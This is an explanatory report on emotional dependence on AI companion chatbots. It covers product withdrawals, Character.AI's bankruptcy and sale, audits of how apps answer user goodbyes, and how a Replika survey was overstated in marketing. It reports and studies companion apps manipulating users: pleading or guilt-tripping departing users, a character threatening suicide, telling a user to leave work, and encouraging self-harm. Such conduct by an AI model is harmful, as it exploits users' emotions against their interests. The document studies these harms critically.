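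These differences make it hard to say how common emotional dependence is, and the figures people quote usually measure use or preference instead. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers cited by De Freitas, 13% used an AI companion daily, and a third had chosen one over a person for a conversation about something important. The Khazanah Research Institute describes a survey of almost 3,000 people in which 21% of those who used AI as a romantic partner preferred communicating with AI to communicating with a real person. But people can prefer a chatbot without needing it. Nadia, for example, might choose hers over a colleague for some subjects without being distressed when it is unavailable.

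The AI Security Institute found that 4% of people in its UK survey used AI for emotional purposes every day. Someone who needs a chatbot for comfort will usually use it at least that often, so the share of British adults who were dependent was probably well below 4% at the time. The share is presumably higher among users of dedicated companion apps, but it can't be determined from usage data.

Doctors have an advantage over survey researchers because they can ask follow-up questions. In The BMJ, Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour suggest that doctors gently ask about chatbot use and then, if necessary, about compulsion, dependency and attachment, according to BMJ Group. A doctor could quickly tell Nadia from Tom by asking each what happened the last time the app was down.

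### Whether the bond is attachment or addiction

De Freitas argues that companion chatbots are "hyper attachment" objects, which prompt unusually strong attachment behaviour. They combine constant availability with apparent empathy and approval, a mixture that no other common object of attachment quite offers. A celebrity can't answer a fan, a diary can't seem to understand its owner, and a friend can do both but is sometimes unavailable or disapproving.

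De Freitas finds evidence for all four functions. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to close friends, and only a family member ranked higher. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. As for separation, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. The short-term relief of loneliness suggests that companions can serve as a safe haven. The evidence for a secure base is the weakest, as De Freitas says. It comes mainly from studies in which students felt more connected to their university after using a wellness app, and teenagers practised social skills with a chatbot. Few such studies have compared the benefit with that of any other kind of support.

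A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reached a more cautious conclusion after reviewing twelve original studies of robots and chatbots. As Dolan reports, the team found that the studies fall short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. It found a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder, and complained that researchers use words such as "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences. One of the twelve studies surveyed students who used Replika. Of these students, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. This is good evidence that they valued it, but feeling supported is only part of attachment.

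The review covers work up to 2025, so it could not assess De Freitas's 2026 paper, and it does not claim to include every relevant study. The records of its first database search were lost, which makes its selection of studies harder to check. It found that twelve studies had not shown attachment, but better studies might.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Impram and Szabo's team accepts that the bonds can be meaningful, and De Freitas told Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se". They disagree mainly about how much evidence is needed to call a bond attachment in the psychologists' sense. Devoted Replika users clearly show some attachment behaviour, especially closeness and distress at separation. But Impram and Szabo's team is right that researchers haven't demonstrated the full pattern, because there isn't enough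 evidence that the companion serves as a secure base. A good test would measure whether users take on something difficult, such as a job interview or a first date, more readily after talking to their companion than after talking to a friend.

The case for calling this dependence an addiction is weaker. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes viewing intensive chatbot use within a framework of behavioural addiction, partly because of clinical observations that it may destabilise vulnerable people. The paper is a viewpoint that gives doctors a reason to watch for such cases but doesn't show how often they occur. Some people may well lose control of their use. To show that chatbots cause a distinct addiction, researchers would need evidence that users repeatedly fail to stop despite serious harm, and that another condition, such as depression, doesn't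 explain this better.

Tom's sleepless night counts as dependence whichever side is right. A person can need something badly without meeting the criteria for attachment or addiction.

### Three withdrawals of service

Companies have taken chatbots away from their users many times. These withdrawals are the nearest thing to an experiment on separation, since researchers can't ethically make people dependent on a chatbot and then take it away.

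In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom felt that a partner had rejected them. Their companions kept the same names and faces but responded differently. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) attributes the reaction to how people judge identity. People decide whether someone is still the same person mostly by deep traits such as personality and memory, so a companion that suddenly turns cold can seem like a different person.

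In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, a model that many found warmer. Users protested that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought it back. Kuyda, then Replika's chief executive, told TBPN that her company had been through this many times and that changing the model was more like replacing someone's partner than upgrading their phone. Replika still ran a small model from 2020 for users who refused to switch.

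De Freitas and three co-authors compared the two events using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The reaction was stronger among users of Replika, the app sold for intimacy, as one would expect if the bond mattered. But Replika's change was also more abrupt, while OpenAI had advertised its new model in advance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bond.

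Character.AI faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators after a boy of 14 who used the app died by suicide. In October 2025, the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day. The ban was meant to protect them, but some found losing access very distressing. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied users' accounts of such endings and argues that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. According to Do and colleagues' summary of the findings, people's reactions depended on how final they thought the change was, whom they held responsible, how much they could do about it and how human they considered the companion.

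### Reactions across many platforms

In September 2026, Do and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far. They identified 30 disruptions, ranging from complete shutdowns to message caps, on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Companies acted for safety or regulatory reasons in 15 cases and for commercial or organisational reasons in 11.

For 19 of the events, the team collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software trained on mental health forums estimated what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The team used the earlier trend and three unaffected forums, including one about films, to project what people would have written without the disruption, and compared this with what they actually wrote.

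After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the figure to about 2.2%. Even a small increase in posts expressing suicidal thoughts matters on a forum with hundreds of thousands of members.

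The effects differed by type of disruption. When a change removed something that users relied on to keep up the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was about 46% higher than for other disruptions. When the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, the immediate change in the odds of expressing loneliness was about 49% higher than when it did. Both estimates are based on 19 events and have wide ranges. However, the language of grief was somewhat more positive after the changes that damaged relationships most.

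The study has three further weaknesses that affect how much it can show about dependence:

- **Choice of events:** Unless users lost access altogether, the team included a disruption only if there was a documented backlash. The results therefore describe changes already known to have upset people, and can't show how users react to a typical update.
- **Who posts:** The researchers measured forums and did not follow individuals. If contented users fell silent and upset ones posted more, the share of distressed posts would rise even if nobody felt worse than before.
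- **Figures of speech:** The software looks for short sequences of words that are common on forums such as r/SuicideWatch. A user who writes that the company killed his companion and that he wants her back may be angry and sad without being suicidal, and the software might not always tell the difference.

### What distress at a loss shows

The reactions are good evidence that many users' bonds were real to them and that a company can hurt people by changing its product. They are also evidence that users were more than annoyed at losing a feature they had paid for. When De Freitas's team asked Replika users how they would feel about various losses, the users expected to be no more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing other favourite products, but to mourn it considerably more.

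*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger over Replika's change to the withdrawal symptoms of an addiction, while accepting that they may not amount to a diagnosis. But mourning isn't dependence. People also grieve, and are sometimes angry, when their dog dies, and we don't call that addiction. People can be distressed at losing good or bad things, so users' distress shows that the chatbot mattered to them, but not whether they would have been better off without it in the first place.

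The following months would be more informative. If a user is sad for two weeks and then sleeps, works and sees people as before, he was attached to the companion and grieved its loss. If months later he still can't sleep, or spends every evening trying to rebuild the character in another app, he was probably dependent on it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of users who had lost or feared losing a companion, and found both patterns. Some users moved their conversation histories to other platforms to recreate the character, while others gradually spent more time with people. Most of the evidence came from interviews and online posts, with no formal diagnoses, so it can't show which outcome is more common.

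By contrast, the two-week break from AI assistants had no detectable effect on volunteers' mood. But the volunteers used ChatGPT mostly for work and had agreed to stop, whereas Replika's users had no choice and lost something more personal. Most chatbot users could probably stop without much distress, though a minority could not.

Distress is also a poor reason to cancel a change that protects people. If Character.AI's open-ended chats were harming teenagers, the teenagers' grief at losing them would not make the chats safe. But their grief would be a reason to make the change more carefully. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those most attached.

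### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Users who depend on a chatbot also depend on its maker staying in business. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", told users that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared, and linked to support resources. Until the auction on 1 December, users could talk to their characters every day but did not know whether the characters would remain available.

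The winning bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for less than three weeks. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Character.AI tried to keep secret that the bidder's backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, until a judge required disclosure. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Both deals still need approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

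If Character.AI sells its app, the buyer would also get users' conversations. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block the sale. They say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI replies that it is not selling to a data buyer, that it is transferring the histories so people can keep their characters, and that it will not transfer the accounts of anyone under 18.

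For a dependent user, both sides have a point. If the chat histories aren't transferred, her character will forget her, and she will suffer the same kind of loss that upset Replika's users. If they are, a firm she has never heard of will acquire everything she confided over the years. She can avoid this by deleting her account, but she would lose the companion too. Nadia could decide to do that in an afternoon, but Tom relies on his companion to sleep and would first have to find another way to manage it.

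## Manipulation and the seller's interest in continued use

A user who can't sleep until he has talked to his chatbot is unlikely to cancel his subscription, so the company earns money from his dependence whether or not it intended to cause it. Critics suspect that some companies make users dependent on purpose, because their chatbots send pleading messages to users who try to leave. Researchers have tested part of this suspicion by saying goodbye to companion apps more than a thousand times and recording the replies.

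### Persuasion, warmth and manipulation

Manipulation means influencing someone's choice by exploiting emotion or weakness, whereas persuasion means giving them reasons. If an app tells a woman that a yearly plan costs a third less than 12 monthly payments, she can check the sum before deciding. If her AI companion says it will be cold all winter unless she buys it a coat, she has nothing to check, because the companion can't feel cold.

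Stirring someone's emotions isn't always manipulative. A brother who says "Mum was frightened when you didn't call" may make his sister feel guilty, but their mother really was frightened, and that is a good reason to call. Warmth need not push anyone towards a choice at all. A kind greeting can improve a man's evening whether he then chats for an hour or goes to bed.

A product has ordinary appeal when people come back because they like what they get. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion as young adults. One of them, who is autistic, thought his $40 was well spent because talking to his character about family problems helped his mental health. That appeal is mostly ordinary, but part of it came from the character, which has no family, claiming that its own family had disliked its autism.

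*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five companion apps, uses the related term "dark pattern" for an interface that arranges choices or information to benefit its designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" is an example. A chatbot that frightened a man into seeing his doctor might be manipulating him, but that wouldn't be a dark pattern if it left him better off.

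### A chatbot that says "I will miss you"

Suppose Nadia, who chats with an AI companion on the train for fun, tells it she is off to meet friends. It replies, "I'll miss you. Have a lovely time!" A month later she tells it she is cancelling her subscription, and it replies, "I'll miss you. Please don't go."

The second reply is close to a real one. When Rauh and colleagues told the apps they would unsubscribe and delete them, Nomi's character begged them to stay and said it "would miss you deeply". Replika's character asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats, as any company's cancellation survey might. HiWaifu's made the user feel slightly guilty, then walked away.

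When a friend says she will miss you, she is telling you about a feeling she expects to have, and that may be a reason to stay or at least to write. A companion app runs its model only to produce messages, so nothing in the app will miss Nadia while she is away, and the words give her no reason to stay in either case. In the first case, they are part of a story she enjoys, and the character lets her go. In the second, they are manipulative because they appeal to her sympathy just as she is deciding what to do with her money.

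When Nadia cancels her subscription, the company could show her an ordinary cancellation page instead of having the character plead with her, even if she wrote the character to be clingy and likes it that way. Her preference is a fair defence of a pleading scene in a story, but cancelling takes place outside the story.

Another useful test is whether the influence would still work if the user understood it. A discount still saves users money after they learn why the company offered it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary written for a Harvard webinar, reports that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. But understanding doesn't always protect people. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), said that people respond to chatbots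 emotionally "in a way that we don't really control".

Careful observers can still disagree about whether a particular message is a dark pattern. Rauh and colleagues' annotators, for example, could not agree on whether a character's thanks after a purchase counted as one.

### How apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23% of 2,650 with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

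The team then tested Flourish and five popular commercial apps. GPT-4o simulated the user for four exchanges, followed by a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
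|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. De Freitas and colleagues call these "real farewells" in their abstract, but only the apps' replies were real. The audit shows what an app does after a short first chat, and the app may act differently with someone who has used it for two years.

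The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some of these replies are mild, since a polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" to a guest. The roughly 13% of manipulative replies that described holding the user back or refusing permission to leave are harder to excuse.

To find out whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

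| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
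| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a plain farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", refers to the number of messages. It is so large partly because people who got a plain farewell sent almost none. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds.

When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, curiosity explained much of the effect. The other tactics tended to provoke anger, which led people to write more but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

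The effect is hard to interpret for two reasons. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may not have wanted to leave. And the plain farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans might also have kept people for 40 seconds. Comparing the manipulative replies with such a question would show how much of the effect comes from manipulation rather than from people answering out of politeness.

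In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. So an app can keep a new user chatting this way, although guilt might work better on someone who has been attached to a character for years.

### Thousands of screenshots from Replika users

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for all kinds of harmful behaviour in 35,390 conversation excerpts. Most came from screenshots that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. The researchers read 2,000 excerpts and had GPT-4o classify the rest. Between them, the researchers and the model labelled 29% of the excerpts as harmful.

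| Behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after the user objects |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user mentions a bullied daughter |
| False information | 18.7% | Calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
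| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging a user who mentions suicide |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Hinting at having watched someone secretly |

The second category includes control (6.2% of harmful excerpts) and manipulation (3.5%). In one case of control, Replika told a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. In one case of manipulation, it asked for a necklace from the app's shop, and the user, who was short of coins, promised to try to get it. The two together make up about 1,000 excerpts, or 3% of the whole collection.

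None of these percentages measures how often Replika misbehaves, because people post conversations that are funny, touching or shocking, and rarely ordinary ones. Some users also provoked the behaviour, as in a popular challenge where they gave Replika an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm, since the researchers found it in only 23% of the random sample they read themselves.

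Posts may instead underreport manipulation, since users can only report tricks they notice. Someone who stays for another hour because the character hinted at a secret may never think of it as a trick. The excerpts are good evidence that Replika behaved in these ways and that many users objected. They can't show how common the behaviour was, and they predate today's models.

### When nobody intended it

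A company could test a hundred farewells on its users and keep the one that holds them in conversation longest. That farewell might work by making people feel guilty, even if nobody at the company intended it. Training a model to prolong conversations could have the same result across thousands of kinds of reply.

This can count as manipulation even if nobody intended it, though some people would say that manipulation requires intent. The definition concerns how an influence works, and guilt works on a user in the same way whoever or whatever produced the message. Intent matters more for blame, but a company that rewards long conversations still can't treat the result as pure accident, just as a firm that pays its salespeople only by commission can't be surprised when they pressure customers.

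Manipulative messages may also have sources other than commercial training. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative farewells came from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect. Users also write many of the characters. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to leave a Character.AI boyfriend, the character threatened to kill himself. A user had based him on a character in a book who has a mental illness. Another participant told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, and its reply expressed worry that he would stop talking to it when his life improved. Lovers in fiction often beg each other to stay, so a model trained on fiction might produce such lines without any commercial pressure.

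So an app's plea doesn't prove that the company designed the app to plead. But De Freitas and colleagues published their results in August 2025, and a company that has known about its app's replies since then and left them unchanged has chosen to keep them. Flourish has no record of such pleas, which makes it harder to argue that they are unavoidable.

### The case that sellers gain from lasting loneliness

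The conflict of interest goes beyond farewells. Critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A companion company's revenue depends on people continuing to use its product.
2. A lonely user who finds human company may use the product less or leave.
3. Therefore, the company earns more if the user stays lonely.

The conclusion is about what a company gains, which may differ from what it does. Dentists earn more from bad teeth, but few people suspect them of causing decay, partly because patients can see the results and professional bodies can punish misconduct. The first safeguard is weaker for AI companions, because someone who has used one for a year can't easily tell whether he would have been less lonely without it.

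The second premise is plausible for some users. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, so people who become less isolated might use them less. Users who treat a companion as a partner seem especially likely to drop it for a human one, and Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) cites an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with it. But a user can have both. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a boyfriend and an AI companion, which sent notifications asking why she was with "a person and not me". Many users also come for entertainment, so a company can keep them even if they aren't lonely. Companies could test the premise by asking departing customers whether they had found a partner or made friends.

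### How the money comes in

The first premise is true of almost any business that wants repeat customers, but "continued use" means different things depending on how a company charges.

A subscriber to a companion app pays the same whether she chats for five minutes or five hours, while the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. Its most profitable customer may be someone who rarely opens the app but never cancels. The company therefore has a strong interest in preventing cancellation and a weaker one in long conversations. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps they tested gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe.

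When an app carries advertising, more use directly brings in more money. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the researchers opened a chat. In the goodbye audit, the two apps that gave manipulative replies most often carried advertising, but so did Chai, which gave them least often of the five commercial apps. Six apps are too few to show whether advertising affects how often an app gives such replies.

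Some apps charge for closeness. Linky, Paradot and Replika have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character and unlock features, such as greater intimacy. Paradot notified the researchers that their character was forming memories, then prompted them to upgrade when they tried to read those memories. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used up her free messages in quarrels with her AI boyfriend and then had to pay to make up with him. A company that charges this way profits from strong feelings at the moment the user is asked to pay, even if the user spends little time on the app.

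Time spent is a poor guide to revenue. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that longer sessions and deeper dependence bring in more revenue for platforms such as Character.AI. Yet Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day in 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, though it blamed legal and regulatory troubles as well as operational ones. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025 and a press report that such apps were on track to earn $120 million that year. That is about $360,000 per app on average, and the largest apps probably take most of the total. Companies whose users spend this much time but bring in so little revenue have a strong incentive to find new ways to charge for that time.

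### Whether harmful products lose their users

Sellers can reply that a company loses customers if its product harms them, so one that wants to keep customers for years has good reason to make them glad they stayed. Angry users also complain to other people. After the farewell experiment, one participant posted the chatbot's reply on Reddit, where other people called such messages "clingy" and "possessive".

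The experiments partly support this reply. Companions that grabbed the user's arm or claimed to need them raised people's stated intention to quit by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. There is also evidence that not everyone forms a strong habit of using companions. De Freitas reports that, four weeks after the three-week Replika trial, word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

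But the reply fails for the tactic that kept people longest, which was hinting at something more to say. This caused no detectable rise in their intention to quit. If real customers react the same way, competition will discourage crude manipulation but not the subtle kind. De Freitas told Karpas that tactics people don't notice are "particularly pernicious". His evidence is limited because participants read and judged only a single exchange with an imaginary app. Over time, people might tire of a character that always has one more thing to say.

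Gradual harm is a similar problem. A man who sees his friends slightly less each month may not connect this with the app, and by the time he does, he may have fewer reasons to leave it. Some users also want to stop and can't. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to give up the app Kindroid but went back because its moving, talking characters seemed so lifelike.

### Designs that bring the interests together

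The simplest remedy is for companions to let users leave. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and stop ending every message with a question. Flourish shows that an app can answer goodbyes without manipulation. Chen and Hiniker based their advice on interviews and didn't test it, so we don't yet know whether users of such an app would be less lonely or less dependent.

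Reminding users that they are talking to an AI is less promising. Luria told Karpas that very few users are unaware of this, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond.

Usage limits have some indirect support. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. But those people mostly used ChatGPT for work, and stopping is very different from a limit of 30 minutes a night, for example. A limit might also cut Tom off just as he is trying to sleep, so it would need to tighten gradually. An app funded by advertising would lose some income, while one funded by subscriptions would save on computing, provided the limit didn't make customers cancel.

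There is somewhat better evidence for prompting users to connect with other people. Students in the six-week trial of a wellness app that did this became less lonely, although the prompts may not have been the reason. A company that gave such prompts to a random half of its new users would learn whether they helped and how many subscriptions it lost because of them.

Companies have at least discussed such changes. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes a Stanford workshop in November 2025, co-organised with Anthropic, where researchers met staff from OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and others. But a well-meaning designer will struggle to defend a feature that sends paying customers away.

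A different customer could change the seller's interest in continued use. A university, for example, could buy a companion app for its first-year students and pay the company partly according to how much their loneliness fell by the end of the year, compared with students who had not been offered it. The company would then earn money when a student made friends and stopped opening the app. The university, not the company, would have to measure loneliness, and do so well after any chat, because otherwise the company would have a reason to make students feel better just before they filled in the questionnaire.

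## How studies become sales claims, and what the law requires of them

A customer choosing a companion app can't measure its effect on loneliness, so she depends on what its maker tells her about the research. Luka, the company behind Replika, has relied heavily on one survey of students. People stated its findings more strongly as they repeated them in the app, in interviews and even in scientific papers. American law already requires companies to have evidence for such claims, but most legal action against companion companies concerns other matters, such as children's safety.

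### The survey behind the claim

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. The Stanford team recruited them by email in late 2021 from a list of the app's users and gave each a $20 gift card. The questionnaire took 40 to 60 minutes and included standard scales of loneliness and social support, as well as 13 open questions.

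Thirty students, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once. About half of all students described Replika as a friend or companion, 18% reported help that resembled therapy, and 24% reported positive changes in their lives. More than a third reported no benefit.

On the loneliness scale, 90% of participants counted as lonely, and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. On the social support scale, 90% had medium or high scores. That scale covers support from other people, but some accounts of the study incorrectly suggest the figure means that 90% felt supported by Replika.

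There is good reason to take the 30 students seriously. Nobody had asked them about suicide, so other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it. They were also more likely than the rest to report feelings of depression (23% compared with 6%). But they can't know what would have happened without Replika. At the time, Replika referred users to a crisis line when they typed words that suggested suicidal thoughts, so the referral may have been what helped some of them.

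The survey had no group of students who didn't use Replika. What Maples and colleagues call the "Comparison Group" is the other 976 Replika users. Comparing them with the users who credit the app with saving their lives can show how the two groups differ, but not whether Replika's users were safer than similar students without it. People whom the app had harmed or bored were also less likely to be using it after a month, or to spend an hour answering questions about it. Maples and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and write that their positive findings "must be further studied before drawing conclusions".

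### How the claim grew

Most of the later versions leave that warning out.

| Where the claim appeared | What it had become | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the survey | 30 students wrote that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide | – |
| Summary of the same paper | 3% reported that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation" | Attempts became thoughts |
| Maples on a podcast | Her work "has actually proven" that companions can halt suicidal thoughts | Users' reports became proof |
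| Host of a podcast with Kuyda | Reducing suicides by "something like 25% or more" | A new number, for deaths that nobody had counted |
| Kuyda in October 2025 | A study with Harvard, in *Nature*, shows that Replika can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts | A different university and journal, and an added effect on loneliness |
| A scientific review in 2026 | 3% of Replika users reported halted suicidal thoughts | Students who answered a survey became users in general |

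The two podcast remarks come from The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a post on a blog run by two of the survey's critics. The review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, is an example of how the finding can lose its context even when nobody is selling anything.

Kuyda described the study to Rödder as one "we did with Harvard". Her description best fits the survey by Maples and colleagues at Stanford, published in *npj Mental Health Research*, which has the same publisher as *Nature* but is much less prestigious. She may have confused the survey with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard, which found that a chat relieved loneliness for a while. However, those experiments used a research chatbot, and their main measure was loneliness.

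The survey can't support her claim about loneliness either, because Maples and colleagues measured loneliness only once. The students they surveyed were lonelier than students in general, since earlier research had found that about 53% of American students were lonely. Lonely students may simply be more likely to install Replika.

Others besides Kuyda have named the wrong journal. Maples told the podcast's host that the paper had appeared in *Nature*. The website Human Progress quotes a Guardian article with the same mistake, and a Stanford repository lists the paper's publisher as "Nature".

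New users see another version on one of Replika's sign-up screens, which The Luddite reproduced in May 2026. The screen attributes this finding to Stanford University: "Stimulation of other human relationships, not displacement, was reported". Maples and colleagues had written only that stimulation was "more likely to be reported" than displacement. In their survey, roughly 23% of students reported that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% (about 80 students) reported that it had displaced them, and more than two thirds reported neither. A new user who read the sign-up screen would reasonably conclude that nobody had reported displacement.

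Luka began using the survey as soon as it came out. According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, someone who appeared to represent Replika announced it on Reddit as evidence that the app helps people "live happier lives". Kuyda talked about it on podcasts and, the same month, announced a mental health coach called Tomo. 404 Media also found posts on the Replika forum with screenshots of users' companions encouraging suicide. A company that tells customers about the 30 students but not about those posts misleads them about what may happen in a crisis.

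### What Replika's manifesto cites

In the May 2026 manifesto, Klochko says Stanford and Harvard have found "again and again" that Replika deepens human connection. He names no study from either university. Two quotations from users appear below the claim, each with an academic reference.

The second, from a 42-year-old woman whose Replika encouraged her to find ways of socialising, is accurate. It comes from *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020). She was one of 66 Replika users recruited through social media in 2019, but 23 of the 66 said that Replika had had no impact on them or that they weren't sure whether it had.

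Klochko credits the first quotation, about losing the fear of judgement, to a 2023 paper by Guingrich and Graziano. Ta and colleagues had published the same sentence three years earlier, quoting a Google Play review. Guingrich and Graziano may have quoted it too, but its original source would still be one anonymous reviewer.

Ta and colleagues used app reviews to learn what kinds of support people mention, and reviews are a sensible source for that. Of 4,434 reviews, they kept the 1,854 that mentioned some form of support. Companionship came up in 77% of those, or about a third of all the reviews. Neither the reviews nor the 66 answers can show how often Replika improves anyone's relationships.

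The manifesto also leaves out Guingrich and Graziano's three-week randomised trial of Replika itself, which found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. A company that cites two researchers in support of a claim should mention their later test of it, even though a manifesto needn't review the literature.

### The critics' letter and the authors' reply

Julia Zimmerman, a researcher at the University of Vermont, and Alejandro Ruiz, a graduate research assistant there, first criticized the survey in *Nature's Folly* (The Luddite, 2024). *npj Mental Health Research* published their formal letter in November 2025, with a reply from Maples and colleagues. In *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, an announcement by her research group, SOCKS, Zimmerman says Maples and colleagues seemed willing "to take Replika's narrative at face value".

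She mainly objects that the paper leaves out an important reason for using Replika. Many users wanted romance or sex, so they might differ from students who want emotional support. Maples and colleagues write that in late 2021 the app "was not programmed to initiate therapeutic or intimate relationships". On the blog, Ruiz and Zimmerman cite a December 2020 post from Replika's Twitter account saying that sexual roleplay required a paid subscription and a romantic relationship with the character. Both statements could be true if Replika allowed romance without initiating it, but readers needed to know that the option existed.

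The researchers reply that they deliberately studied users, not marketing, and that later advertising can't show who used the app in 2021. This is a fair answer to critics who rely on the erotic advertisements of 2023, but it doesn't address the Twitter post, which appeared about a year before the survey.

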